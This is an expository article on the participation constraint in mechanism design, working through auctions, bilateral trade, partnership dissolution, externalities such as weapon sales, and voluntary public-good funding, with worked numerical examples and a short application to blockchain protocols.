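# The participation constraint, and whether protocol participants gain by deviating

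## What a participation constraint is

A participation constraint requires that everyone who joins a scheme and follows its rules do at least as well as they would by staying out. Economists also call it individual rationality, and they use it in the theory of auctions, contracts and public projects. Designers of blockchains and other computer protocols rely on it too, often without using the name.

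Suppose four colleagues share a taxi home and split the $40 fare equally. Three of them would each pay up to $25 for the ride, but the fourth lives close to the office and would pay at most $6. The ride is worth $81 to the four of them together, about twice the fare, but the fourth colleague will walk because her share is $10 and nobody can make her get in. To keep her, an organiser could ask each colleague what the ride is worth to them and charge half that amount. If everyone answers truthfully, this raises $40.50 and leaves the fourth colleague $3 better off than walking. But only the riders know what the ride is worth to them, and they can pay less by lying. A colleague who says $6 instead of $25 saves $9.50.

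### Joining and obeying

Economists call a scheme of this kind a mechanism. Leonid Hurwicz, who founded the field of mechanism design, defined a mechanism as a system in which participants send messages and a preset rule assigns an outcome to every collection of messages. *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) uses the word "type" for a participant's private information, such as what the taxi ride is worth to them. The paper is the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background to the Nobel prize that Hurwicz shared with Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson.

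Utility is a number that measures how much a participant values an outcome. It is usually money received minus money paid, plus the value of any goods or information. *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (von Neumann and Morgenstern, 1944) simplifies further by assuming that every participant's aim is money. This assumption can fail, and *A Survey of the Theory of Games* (Luce and Raiffa, 1954) gives the example of poker players who bluff for the thrill, with little regard to their expected winnings. The outside option is what a participant gets by never joining. Authors usually set it to zero, so a positive utility means the participant gains by joining.

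Write U(r, t) for the expected utility of a participant whose true type is t but who behaves as the rules prescribe for type r, while everyone else is honest. Write w(t) for the outside option. The two requirements are then

- incentive compatibility: U(t, t) ≥ U(r, t) for every t and r;
- participation: U(t, t) ≥ w(t) for every t.

Both lines have an honest participant's payoff on the left. The incentive compatibility constraint compares it with the payoff from some other behaviour inside the scheme, and the participation constraint compares it with the payoff from staying out. If everyone who joins pays the same fee f, whatever they do afterwards, the fee appears on both sides of the incentive compatibility constraint and cancels. It lowers only the left side of the participation constraint, so a large enough fee always violates that constraint.

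*Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (Myerson, 2007) gives an example with one seller, one buyer and a single object. The object is worth $0 or $80 to the seller and $100 or $20 to the buyer, each with probability one half, and neither knows the other's value. A mediator asks both for their values and, whenever the buyer's is higher, recommends a sale at the price halfway between. An honest trader never loses by this, so the participation constraint holds, but incentive compatibility fails because a seller who values the object at $0 gains by lying. If he tells the truth, he sells at $10 or $50, an average of $30. If he claims that the object is worth $80 to him, he sells half the time at $90, an average of $45.

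Myerson fixes this by making it risky for an eager trader to pretend to be reluctant. Two eager traders still trade at $50, but when one trader is eager and the other reluctant, the sale goes through only with probability q, at a price that leaves the eager side a profit of y. An eager seller now expects a profit of 0.5qy + 25 from honesty and 0.5q(100 − y) from lying, so she does at least as well by being honest if q ≤ 25/(50 − y). A reluctant buyer pays y for something worth $20 to her, so she takes part only if y ≤ 20. The highest probability of trade that meets both conditions is q = 5/6, at y = 20. Eager traders then expect a profit of $33.33 and reluctant ones exactly zero. If the mediator could force people to take part, y = 25 would allow q = 1 and every worthwhile sale would go through, but reluctant traders would lose $5 on each sale they made. Among plans of this form, letting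 people refuse therefore means losing at least one sixth of the sales between an eager and a reluctant trader.

Suppose the mediator now charges each trader $5 for the service. Eager traders expect $28.33 whether they lie or not, so they are still indifferent. A reluctant seller expects to lose $5 if he is honest and $45 if he poses as eager, so he still prefers honesty. The fee doesn't change how traders rank honesty against lying, but reluctant traders will stay home because they expect to lose money by taking part.

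Their absence also gives an eager seller a reason to lie. If a buyer participates, he can infer that she is eager too. He then earns $50 by reporting honestly, but (5/6) × $80, or about $67, by claiming to be reluctant. Myerson notes the same temptation for a seller who learns the buyer's report before making his own. The incentive constraint held on the assumption that all types would participate, so a fee that violates the participation constraint can also break incentive compatibility by changing which types participate.

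### What a party knows when it decides

Whether a scheme passes the participation test depends on when people make up their minds. Economists distinguish three moments.

At the *ex ante* stage, a party decides whether to take part before learning its own type. With the $5 fee, a trader who does not yet know whether she will be eager or reluctant signs up, because she expects half of $33.33, less the fee, or $11.67. At the *interim* stage, a party knows its own type but nobody else's, and the reluctant trader refuses because she faces a certain loss of $5. At the *ex post* stage, a party knows everything, including the outcome, and the constraint holds only if the party never wishes it had stayed out. The fee violates this constraint even for an eager seller, since with probability 1/12 he meets a reluctant buyer, the mediator's lottery goes against the sale, and he has paid $5 for nothing.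 (Under a looser convention, which averages over the mechanism's own lotteries, the eager seller's constraint is satisfied.) A scheme that satisfies the ex post constraint also satisfies the other two, because an average of outcomes that are each no worse than staying out is itself no worse. A scheme can satisfy an earlier constraint without satisfying the later ones, as Myerson's plan does with the fee, when it meets only the ex ante constraint. Without the fee, the plan satisfies all three.

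Whether a scheme is usable can depend on the stage at which the participation constraint must hold. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet showed in 1979 how a group could pay for a public good, such as a drainage system, efficiently while getting members to report honestly what it is worth to them. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, their mechanism violates the interim constraint because some people would rather not take part once they know their own type, so it works only where participation is compulsory. If participation is voluntary and the project needs unanimous consent, the chance of funding it can fall towards zero as the group grows. The Academy offers this as a partial explanation of why English villages enclosed fields and drained marshes much earlier than French villages, which required unanimity. The match is suggestive, but villages in the two countries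 differed in much else.

All of these tests assume that the other participants follow the rules. Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2018), in *The Hurwicz Program, Past and Suggestions for the Future*, ask what happens to someone who follows the rules when others do not. Hurwicz had called rules non-confiscatory if they left nobody worse off than at the start, but he required this only of equilibrium outcomes, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy. In some mechanisms, a trader who plays her equilibrium strategy can lose everything she brought if the others do not play theirs.

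Postlewaite and Schmeidler describe three levels of protection. Under the weakest, the trader can respond to whatever the others do in a way that leaves her no worse off than at the start. Under the second, she has a single strategy that is safe whatever the others do. Under the strongest, her equilibrium strategy is itself safe in this way. A trading game they had designed in 1978 reaches the second level, but the safe strategy always leaves the trader with the goods she came with, so she can rule out a loss only by giving up any gain. Designers who expect attackers among a protocol's participants would naturally want the strongest guarantee.

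### Where the requirement came from

The idea is older than mechanism design. In the theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern, a division of the winnings is a candidate for the solution of a game only if each player receives at least what they could secure alone. Aumann (1961), in *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments*, wrote the condition as xᵢ ≥ vᵢ, where xᵢ is player i's payoff and vᵢ is the most that i can guarantee without help from the others. Aumann called it "individual rationality" and treated it as already familiar from the literature. The phrase was therefore in use by July 1960, when the journal received the paper, but it is unclear who coined it.

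Later economists used the same phrase with a different benchmark. Aumann's player remains in the game, where the others may act against him. A trader who leaves a market keeps her goods, so Maskin (2015), in *Friedrich von Hayek and mechanism design*, calls a mechanism individually rational if it leaves consumers at least as well off as with their initial endowments. The two benchmarks are the same as long as the others cannot hurt someone who stays away.

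In a 1972 paper on decentralised economies, Hurwicz combined the participation requirement with incentive compatibility. His standard of incentive compatibility was stricter than the one above, since honesty had to be each participant's best strategy whatever the others did. Ledyard (2018), in *Incentive Compatibility*, states Hurwicz's participation requirement as a no-trade option, an allocation at which each participant may remain. Hurwicz proved that no mechanism for a standard exchange economy can meet both requirements and also guarantee an efficient outcome, one from which nobody could gain without someone else losing.

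After that result, economists began looking for the best outcome the constraints allow instead of full efficiency. Myerson's papers from 1979 to 1983 did much to make this a routine calculation. The designer picks a goal, such as maximizing the seller's revenue in Myerson's optimal auction, and looks for the rules that best achieve it while satisfying incentive compatibility and, where people are free to refuse, the participation constraint.

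### The same question for protocols

A protocol is a set of instructions for computers that exchange messages, and the honest strategy is to follow them exactly. Many of the protocols discussed below run on a blockchain, a ledger of transactions that many computers keep in agreement without a central operator. Some blockchains can also run smart contracts, which are programs that hold money and pay it out by fixed rules. A smart contract can take a deposit from each party and return it only to those who complete their steps, which would otherwise require a trusted third party.

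One operator can run many computers under many names, and separate operators can collude. Protocol designers therefore consider whether coalitions, as well as individuals, can gain by deviating. A coalition is a group that acts together to maximize the sum of its members' utilities, so it gains from a move that costs one member $10 and earns another $15.

Designers also have to allow for lucky guesses. A single guess at a random secret key of λ binary digits succeeds with probability 2^(−λ), which is about 3 in 10³⁹ at λ = 128. Such guesses would violate a strict requirement that no deviation ever bring any gain, so cryptographers ignore negligible gains. A quantity is negligible if, for every power c, it eventually falls below 1/λᶜ and stays there as the security parameter λ grows.

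With these terms, a protocol is a coalition-resistant equilibrium if, for every coalition within a stated size and every deviation that it has the computing power to carry out,

u(deviate) ≤ u(honest) + negligible,

where u is the coalition's expected utility and everyone outside the coalition is honest. Cryptographers also call the property CSP fairness, for cooperative strategy-proofness. It is incentive compatibility extended to groups, with a small allowance for luck.

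Like incentive compatibility, a coalition-resistant equilibrium does not guarantee that joining is worthwhile. Suppose a smart contract takes a $100 deposit from every party, charges $5 for its services, and returns the deposit to those who follow the protocol. Honest parties lose $5 and silent ones lose $105. If the contract pays out nothing else and reliably detects every deviation, no coalition can gain by deviating, so the protocol is a coalition-resistant equilibrium, but nobody has a reason to join. The equilibrium inequality yields a participation constraint only if doing nothing is among the deviations it covers and pays at least as much as staying out. Honest play is then worth at least the outside option, up to a negligible amount.

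## Auctions and bilateral trade: where the constraint comes from

Economists usually state the participation constraint as a separate condition, and auctions show why. In *Optimal Auction Design*, Myerson (1981) looked for the auction that earns a seller the most from a single object when only the bidders know what it is worth to them. Myerson calls an auction feasible if it never allocates more than one object and satisfies incentive compatibility and the interim participation constraint. The outside option is worth zero because a bidder who stays away gets no object and pays nothing.

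An auction can have any number of rounds and any bidding rules, but Myerson needed to consider only auctions in which bidders report their values to the seller. If a bidder in some other auction does best by following a certain strategy, the seller could instead ask for her value and play that strategy for her. The outcome would be the same, and she would have no reason to lie, because a lie would only make the seller play a strategy that she could have chosen in the original auction but didn't. Economists call this argument the revelation principle.

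### The payoff formula

Each bidder has a value v between 0 and 1, independent of the other bidders' values. A bidder who reports v wins with probability Q(v) and makes an expected payment of T(v). If she reports her true value, her expected utility is U(v) = vQ(v) − T(v).

Now suppose she reports r instead. She wins with probability Q(r) and pays T(r) on average, just like a bidder whose value really is r, but the object is worth v − r more to her when she wins. Her expected utility from the lie is therefore U(r) + (v − r)Q(r), and incentive compatibility requires

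U(v) ≥ U(r) + (v − r)Q(r).

The same must hold with the two values swapped, since a bidder with value r must not gain by reporting v. For v > r, the two inequalities together give

Q(r) ≤ [U(v) − U(r)] / (v − r) ≤ Q(v).

A bidder with a higher value must therefore win at least as often. As r approaches v, the fraction in the middle becomes the slope of U, and the two sides squeeze it to Q(v) (except perhaps at isolated points where Q jumps). Adding up the slope from 0 to v gives the payoff formula:

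U(v) = U(0) + ∫₀ᵛ Q(s) ds.

Once the seller has decided who wins in each case, incentive compatibility determines every bidder's expected payoff except for a constant, U(0), which is the payoff of a bidder who values the object at zero. A bidder with value v gets U(0) plus the integral of the probability of winning over values from 0 to v. Incentive compatibility doesn't limit U(0), because a flat fee reduces the payoffs from honesty and lying equally. The participation constraint does limit it, by requiring U(v) ≥ 0 for every bidder. Since the integral is never negative, this holds whenever U(0) ≥ 0. A seller who wants to maximize revenue will therefore set U(0) to zero. Bidders with higher values still keep the integral, which economists call their information rent, because they could have pretended to value the object less.

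It follows that two auctions earn the same revenue on average if they always pick the same winner and give the lowest type the same payoff. Myerson called this the revenue equivalence theorem. If two bidders have values uniform on [0, 1] and the higher bidder always wins, then Q(v) = v and U(v) = v²/2, so a bidder with value v must pay v²/2 on average. In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the other's bid, she wins with probability v and then pays v/2 on average. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays her own bid, she does best to bid half her value, and her average payment is also v²/2. Averaged over all values, each bidder pays 1/6, so the seller earns 1/3.

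### The best reserve price

The seller can do better by setting a reserve price R, below which he will not sell. A bidder with a value under R now never wins and earns zero. A bidder with a higher value earns (v² − R²)/2, so her expected payment is v² − (v² − R²)/2 = (v² + R²)/2. Averaging over values from R to 1 and adding the two bidders together gives the formula that Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Optimal Auctions*, use for this case:

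revenue = (1 + 3R² − 4R³) / 3.

Expected revenue is highest at a reserve of R = 1/2, where it is 5/12. With this reserve, the seller loses a sale when both values are below 1/2. This happens a quarter of the time and would have brought in 1/6 on average, so it costs the seller 1/24 in expected revenue. Half the time, exactly one value is above 1/2, and the winner pays 1/2 instead of an average of 1/4, which adds 1/8 to expected revenue. The net gain is 1/12. Setting the reserve too high can eliminate this gain, since a reserve of 3/4 earns 1/3, the same as no reserve.

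No other auction beats 5/12. The seller's revenue from one bidder is the average of vQ(v) − U(v). By the payoff formula, raising Q at some value s also raises the payoff of every bidder above s, who make up a fraction 1 − s of the total. Subtracting these rents leaves

revenue from one bidder = ∫₀¹ (2v − 1) Q(v) dv − U(0).

The integral is largest if the object goes to the bidder with the higher value whenever 2v − 1 is positive, and to nobody otherwise. For other distributions, v − (1 − F(v))/f(v) replaces 2v − 1, where F(v) is the probability of a value below v and f is the density. The same rule works as long as this expression rises with v, and Myerson gives a smoothing procedure for the cases where it doesn't. If bidders' values come from different distributions, the rule can favour the weaker bidder. Suppose a strong bidder's value is uniform between 0 and 100 and a weak bidder's is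 uniform between 0 and 60. The expression is then 2v − 100 for the strong bidder and 2v − 60 for the weak one, so a weak bidder with a value of 45 beats a strong one with a value of 60. This handicap discourages the strong bidder from understating their value.

The seller accepts some waste to raise his revenue. With a single bidder, his best option is to offer the object at a price of 1/2. This earns him 1/4 on average, but half the time he keeps an object he has no use for. If he had to sell whenever the bidder's value was positive, she would claim that it was close to zero and he would earn nothing.

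If the seller could compel people to bid, he could charge each of the two bidders an entry fee e on top of the best auction. Honesty would remain an equilibrium, U(0) would fall to −e, and revenue would rise to 5/12 + 2e. With e = 1, the seller would take in about 2.42 for an object that nobody values at more than 1. Revenue would grow without limit as the fee rose, so there is no optimal auction without the participation constraint.

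When bidders can refuse to take part, an entry fee changes who enters. Suppose the seller charges 1/4 to enter a second-price auction with no reserve. A bidder with a value of exactly 1/2 wins only if the other stays out, which happens half the time, and then pays nothing beyond the fee. Her expected gain before the fee is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, which just covers it. Bidders below 1/2 stay out and bidders above 1/2 enter, so the object goes to the same person as under a reserve of 1/2, and the seller again earns 5/12 on average. The fee meets the interim constraint if bidders with low values stay out, but it violates the ex post constraint because some bidders pay 1/4 and lose the auction. Under a reserve price, losers pay nothing.

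### When both sides can walk away

In an auction, the seller can keep the object when the bids are low, and he need not reveal anything himself. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, applied the payoff formula to a sale in which both the seller and the buyer have private information and both can refuse. The object is worth v to the buyer, and giving it up costs the seller c. The theorem rests on the following assumptions:

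- v and c are independent, and each has a positive density over an interval;
- the two intervals overlap, so neither trader can be sure that a trade is worthwhile;
- both traders care about expected gains, and an extra dollar is always worth the same to them;
- nobody outside the deal puts money in or takes it out;
- the participation constraint holds for both traders at the interim stage.

Under these assumptions, no incentive-compatible mechanism guarantees that the object changes hands whenever v is greater than c. The proof adds up the information rents that honest traders must receive and compares the total with the gains from trade.

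Take v and c uniform on [0, 1]. If every worthwhile trade goes through, a buyer with value v trades with probability v, so she expects her lowest type's payoff plus v²/2. For the seller the formula runs in the other direction, because a high cost is a disadvantage. He trades with probability 1 − c and expects the payoff of a seller with cost 1, plus (1 − c)²/2. Each rent averages 1/6, so the two traders need 1/3 between them even if the worst-off types get nothing. But half of all pairs have something to gain, and their average gain is 1/3, so trade creates only 1/6. The worst-off buyer and the worst-off seller must together make up the difference:

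U_buyer(0) + U_seller(1) = 1/6 − 1/3 = −1/6.

At least one of them expects a loss and will refuse to take part. For other distributions, the shortfall is the integral of (1 − F_buyer(t)) F_seller(t) over the intersection of the two intervals, and it is positive whenever they overlap.

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payments make honesty optimal by giving each participant the whole benefit that their participation creates. If the buyer's value is v = 0.8 and the seller's cost is c = 0.3, the buyer pays 0.3 and the seller receives 0.8. Neither can change their own price by lying, but an intermediary has to supply the missing 0.5. The intermediary's average loss is 1/6.

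An intermediary might try to recover its subsidy by charging an entry fee. Segal and Whinston, in *Property Rights and the Efficiency of Bargaining*, use this idea in a proof that needs no integrals. A buyer with value 0 never has a reason to trade, so she gains nothing from the VCG payments and will pay no fee. The same is true of a seller with cost 1. If every type pays the same fee and must be willing to join, the fee is zero, and the intermediary's subsidy equals the entire expected gain from trade.

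The theorem can fail when some of its assumptions are dropped. Myerson and Satterthwaite describe a seller whose cost is 1 or 4 and a buyer whose value is 0 or 3, each with probability one half. A fixed price of 2, with either side free to refuse, produces every worthwhile trade. But if there is even a small density of values between these points, efficiency is impossible again. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) drops the assumption that a dollar is worth the same to a trader however much money she has. It assumes instead that people want the object more as they get richer, and shows that efficient trade is then possible if private information does not affect the traders' utility too strongly.

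### The best feasible trade

If efficient trade needs a subsidy and nobody will pay it, the buyer and seller have to give up some worthwhile trades. In the uniform case, the participation constraint requires the gap v − c to average at least 1/2 over the trades that take place. If every worthwhile trade takes place, the average gap is only 1/3. Dropping the trades with the smallest gaps raises the average with the least loss of total gain. If the rule allows only trades with a gap of at least g, the average gap is g + (1 − g)/3, which reaches 1/2 at g = 1/4.

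The best feasible rule therefore allows a trade only when the object is worth at least 1/4 more to the buyer than to the seller. Trade occurs with probability 9/32 and yields an average gain of 1/2 when it does, so the expected gain is 9/64, about 84% of the possible 1/6. Only 9/16 of the worthwhile trades take place, but the ones lost are those with the smallest gains.

A simple bargaining game studied earlier by Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson achieves this. The seller and the buyer each name a price at the same time, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. In the equilibrium that Myerson and Satterthwaite use, a seller with cost c asks for 2c/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value v offers 2v/3 + 1/12. A seller with a cost of 0.3 therefore asks for 0.45. A buyer with a value of 0.8 offers about 0.62 and gets the object for about 0.53. A buyer with a value of 0.5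 offers about 0.42, so there is no trade, though both sides would have gained at a price of 0.4. Nobody trades at a loss in this equilibrium, so it also meets the ex post constraint.

If the traders can deal only through a broker who wants to maximise profit, fewer trades happen. The broker does best by offering the seller v − 1/2 and charging the buyer c + 1/2, so they trade only if v − c is at least 1/2. The broker earns 1/24 on average, and the total gain falls to 1/12, half of what efficient trade would create.

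### Signing before the types are known

The deficit disappears if the two traders can bind themselves before they learn v and c. The VCG payments make honesty the best choice whatever the others do, but they generally leave the organiser with a surplus or a deficit. In *Incentives and Incomplete Information*, D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet required only that honesty be best on average when the others are honest, and found payments that balance in every case. They imposed no participation constraint, and their main construction assumes that each participant's beliefs about the others do not depend on the participant's own type.

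Under their rule, each participant receives the average benefit that their report brings to the others, and the others pay for it. Consider the uniform trading example again. If the buyer reports v, the seller gives up the object whenever c is below v, which costs him v²/2 on average, so the buyer pays him v²/2. If the seller reports c, the buyer gets the object whenever v is above c, which is worth (1 − c²)/2 to her on average, so she pays him that amount too. This arrangement favours the seller, but a fixed payment of 1/4 in the other direction evens out the gains without affecting anyone's incentives. Altogether the buyer pays

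1/4 + (v² − c²)/2,

whether or not the object changes hands, and the seller receives exactly that sum.

Honesty is optimal for both traders, every worthwhile trade goes through, and no outsider has to contribute. Before learning her value, the buyer expects to gain 1/12, and so does the seller before learning his cost, so both will sign. Once the buyer knows her value v, she expects v²/2 − 1/12, which is negative if v is below about 0.41. A buyer with a value of 0 expects to lose 1/12, because she makes payments for an object she will never want. Sellers with costs above about 0.59 also expect to lose. If traders can still leave at this stage, many will, and the scheme loses the money it needs to pay the rest.

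### Changing who owns the object

The outside option matters as much as the timing. *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer, 1987) studies partners who each own a share of an asset, such as heirs to a house that only one of them will keep. A partner who holds a share r and values the whole asset at v can refuse to deal and keep a share worth rv. The paper's explicit participation constraint is that every partner must expect at least rv, whatever their value.

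In a sale, the types who gain least are the buyer with the lowest value and the seller with the highest cost, because neither expects to trade. A partner who co-owns an asset does not know in advance whether he will end up buying or selling. If he values the asset highly, he expects to gain by buying the others out, and if he values it little, by selling his share. The type who gains least has a value between these extremes, at which his chance of ending up with the asset equals the share he already owns. He has little reason to lie, since exaggerating his value would help him as a seller but hurt him as a buyer.

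With two partners and values uniform on [0, 1], the payoff formula gives a simple test. Let the partners own r and 1 − r. A partner has the higher value with probability v, so the worst-off type of the partner who owns r has v = r, and other types gain (v − r)²/2 more than that. The average rents of the two partners add up to 1/3 − r(1 − r). Giving the asset to whichever partner values it more creates a gain of 1/6 on average. What remains for the two worst-off types is

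r(1 − r) − 1/6.

If one partner owns everything, this expression equals −1/6, the deficit found by Myerson and Satterthwaite. With equal shares it equals +1/12, so everyone can gain without a subsidy. It reaches zero when the larger share is about 79%, and efficient dissolution is possible up to that point. Cramton and colleagues prove that, for any number of partners whose values come from the same distribution, efficient dissolution is always possible when shares are equal and never possible when one partner owns everything.

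Equal partners can use a simple auction. Each submits a sealed bid, and the higher bidder takes the asset and pays the other partner half of the winning bid. The payment doesn't depend on how much each partner owned, so in the uniform case a partner with more than 57.7% may refuse to take part. Cramton and colleagues also designed a bidding game that compensates the larger owner in advance, which works for shares up to 79%.

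Cramton and colleagues were inspired by a US Federal Communications Commission plan to award licences for mobile telephone networks by lottery. A lottery replaces many equal claims with a single owner, who then has the same problem selling to buyers as any other seller. They suggest that the applicants would do better to pool their claims, win the lottery for certain and auction the licence among themselves.

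Their paper also shows how much can depend on the choice of outside option. Samuelson had earlier studied a similar problem, but required only that partners prefer taking part to losing their shares, which sets the outside option at zero even for someone who owns the asset. Efficient trade meets this weaker requirement even with a single owner in the uniform case. The two worst-off types can then each receive 1/6, because an owner who refuses to cooperate can lose the asset under the rules.

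Segal and Whinston consider another way to divide ownership, in which one party has an option to take the object at a fixed price. If both values are uniform on [0, 1] and the price is 1/2, efficient trade requires a subsidy of 1/24 by their formula, compared with 1/6 under outright ownership. But when there is no subsidy, diluting ownership only slightly, with an option price close to 0 or 1, leads to smaller total gains than giving one party the object outright. Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, extend the question to two people who negotiate over two assets, where efficiency again depends on how ownership is divided.

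### Bidders who lose after the fact

All the calculations above assume that values are independent. If they are correlated, a seller may be able to take away the bidders' information rents while still respecting the interim participation constraint. Myerson's 1981 paper has an example with two bidders, each of whom values the object at 10 or 100. Both values are 10 with probability 1/3, both are 100 with probability 1/3, and they differ with probability 1/3. Each bidder therefore thinks the other is twice as likely to have the same value as a different one.

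The seller charges as follows:

| Reports | What happens |
|---|---|
| Both high | One bidder, picked at random, buys the object for 100 |
| One high, one low | The high bidder buys it for 100; the low bidder pays 30 and gets nothing |
| Both low | One bidder, picked at random, gets the object and 5 in cash; the other gets 15 in cash |

A high bidder who tells the truth always earns zero. A low bidder loses 30 with probability 1/3 and gains 15 with probability 2/3, which also averages zero. Anyone who reports a low value must bet that the other bidder's value is low too. The bet is fair for someone who really has a low value, but a high bidder who lies will probably lose it. Her expected loss on the bet cancels the expected gain from getting the object cheaply. The seller earns 70 on average, which is the object's full expected value to the bidder who values it most.

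The interim constraint holds with equality for every type, yet a low bidder has a one in three chance of paying 30 and receiving nothing. If bidders could leave after seeing the outcome, those who owed 30 would leave and the scheme would fail. Myerson calculates that the seller can earn at most 66⅔ if he is never allowed to pay the bidders. He earns this by keeping the object when both values are low and otherwise selling it to a high bidder for 100, so nobody makes a loss.

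Cremer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, identified exactly when bidders' information about each other allows a seller to earn as much as if he knew all their values. Their work, including a 1985 paper, suggested that this is possible in almost every setting with a fixed, finite number of types. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, showed that this conclusion depends on how one defines the set of possible settings, and in particular on leaving out mixtures of the settings it includes.

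The side bets can also be impractical, because they can be large and Myerson's calculation assumes that bidders don't mind risk. *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003) cites a proof by Robert that full extraction fails if bidders are averse to risk or if there is a limit on how much they can lose. According to the paper, it also fails if payments can depend only on the bids, as they do in most real auctions.

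## Selling a dangerous good: when staying out is not neutral

The outside option in an ordinary auction is worth zero, but a country that refuses to bid for a weapon is still affected by who buys it. Economists call such an effect on someone outside the deal an externality. In *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996) showed how a seller can profit from it.

In the model, each buyer first accepts or rejects the seller's scheme, and those who accept then play it. The seller can't charge a buyer who refuses, or force the object on them. But he can announce in advance what he will do with the object if a particular buyer refuses, and by assumption he keeps his word.

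### Paying for no sale

Suppose two countries each value a weapon at 2, and each would suffer a loss of 10 if the other owned it. The seller announces these rules:

- If both countries join, he keeps the weapon and each pays him 10.
- If only one joins, it gets the weapon for 2.
- If neither joins, he keeps the weapon and nobody pays.

A country that expects its rival to join loses 10 whether it joins or refuses. If it expects the rival to refuse, it gets zero either way. Jehiel and colleagues reduce each payment by the smallest unit of money, which makes joining strictly better whatever the rival does. The seller earns 20, minus these small reductions, and sells nothing.

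He would earn only 12 from a sale. The winner would pay 2 for having the weapon and another 10 for keeping it away from its rival. The loser would pay nothing, since joining would not spare it the loss of 10. With any number of buyers, the most the seller can earn is

(sum of every buyer's worst possible loss) + max(0, S),

where S is the largest surplus from a sale, meaning the winner's value minus the harm to all the others. In the example this is 20 + max(0, 2 − 10) = 20. The seller therefore sells only when a sale creates more value than harm, and in this sense the outcome is efficient.

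The participation constraint holds because each country gets −10 whether it joins or refuses. Yet each country is 10 worse off than if the seller had never appeared. His threat, which he never has to carry out, has lowered their outside option from 0 to −10.

The countries would save 20 by refusing together, so a coalition would refuse. Jehiel and colleagues argue that this plan fails if the countries can't pay each other, because each would gain slightly by joining and buying the weapon for just under 2. A binding side contract, in which colluders commit to a plan and a division of the gains, would remove that incentive. According to the paper, buyers who can make such payments can improve on anything the seller arranges, unless one of them values the object far more than everything else at stake. But if the seller anticipates a particular agreement, he can design a scheme that gives some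 members a reason to break it.

*Strategic Nonparticipation* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 1996) shows that bringing the seller into the agreement doesn't make it stable. If the two countries pay him to keep the weapon, they can do better by withholding the money and refusing to buy. If they pay him nothing, he and one of the countries both gain from a sale at a price of 1. If one country agrees to buy at that price, its rival will pay the seller more to cancel the sale.

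The seller's own promises are also open to doubt. If one country refuses to pay, he would rather accept 5 from it to call off the sale than sell to its rival for 2. A country that expects this has less reason to pay 10 at the start. Even after both countries have paid, he still has a weapon that he could sell.

Ukraine solved this last problem by dismantling its weapons. It had inherited 176 intercontinental missiles from the Soviet Union. The United States and Russia had no use for them but feared they would spread. In 1994 the United States gave Ukraine $350 million in economic aid and another $350 million towards dismantling, and Russia reportedly cancelled about $900 million of debt. Jehiel and colleagues interpret these payments as a sign that Ukraine's strategy was partly economic. The payments resemble the model's no-sale outcome, but the paper gives no evidence that Ukraine threatened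 to sell to anyone.

The threat still works when the seller doesn't know the buyers' values. In another example from the paper, each of two buyers has a value uniform on [0, 1]. The harm each would do to the other by owning the object is also uniform on [0, 1] and independent of the values. The seller threatens that if one buyer refuses to take part, the other will get the object, so a buyer who refuses expects to lose 1/2. In the payoff formula from the previous section, the participation constraint becomes U(0) ≥ −1/2 instead of U(0) ≥ 0.

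The seller's best scheme raises the reserve price from 1/2 to 3/4 and charges every buyer at least 3/8, including those who have no chance of winning. He earns about 1.11 on average, compared with 5/12 when there is no externality. By the payoff formula, even a buyer with a value of 1 expects −1/2 + 7/32, or about −0.28, so every type would prefer that there were no auction.

### Letting someone else pay

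Ordinary auctions contain no threats aimed at particular buyers, and in some of them a buyer does better by staying out. Jehiel and Moldovanu describe three competing firms and a patent that only the third can use. Suppose the patent is worth 2 to firm 3, and each of the other firms would lose 10 in profits if firm 3 had it. If all three take part in a first-price auction, firm 1 or firm 2 buys the patent for just over 2 to keep it from firm 3.

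Whichever firm pays would have done better to stay out and let the other one buy. So there is no equilibrium in which all three firms take part. A firm can commit to staying out by missing the deadline for a compulsory deposit, for example.

Keeping the patent from firm 3 protects firms 1 and 2 equally, whichever of them pays. Economists call this kind of benefit a non-excludable public good, meaning that nobody can be shut out of it and one person's use leaves no less for others. Saijo and Yamato (1999), in *A voluntary participation game with a non-excludable public good*, pointed out that earlier designers of schemes for funding such goods assumed everyone had to take part. In their model, people decide simultaneously whether to join. The participants then learn who else has joined and play the scheme, while outsiders keep their money and still enjoy whatever the participants build. In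 many situations, full participation is not an equilibrium.

Saijo and Yamato (2001), in *Voluntary Participation in the Design of Non-excludable Public Goods Provision Mechanisms*, give a small example, which could describe two towns that share a flood barrier. Each town has 10 to spend. If it keeps x and the barrier has size y, which also costs y, the town's utility is x^0.6 × y^0.4. The scheme splits the cost equally when both join, and at that price both want a barrier of size 8. Each then pays 4 and keeps 6. A town that joins alone also pays 4, but gets a barrier of only half the size. One town's utility is then:

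| | Other town joins | Other town stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Join | 6.73 | 5.10 |
| Stay out | 6.93 | 0 |

Each town prefers to stay out if the other joins, and to build alone if the other stays out. Unless the towns randomise, exactly one of them joins in equilibrium, and the barrier is half the size they would have chosen together.

No other way of sharing the cost can keep both towns in. Each needs a utility of at least 6.93 to stay. If they keep x₁ and x₂, then x₁ + x₂ + y = 20, so the town that keeps less, x, has 2x + y ≤ 20. The highest utility it can reach is 6.73, at x = 6 and y = 8. The argument assumes that no outsider contributes money and that a town joining alone builds whatever suits it best.

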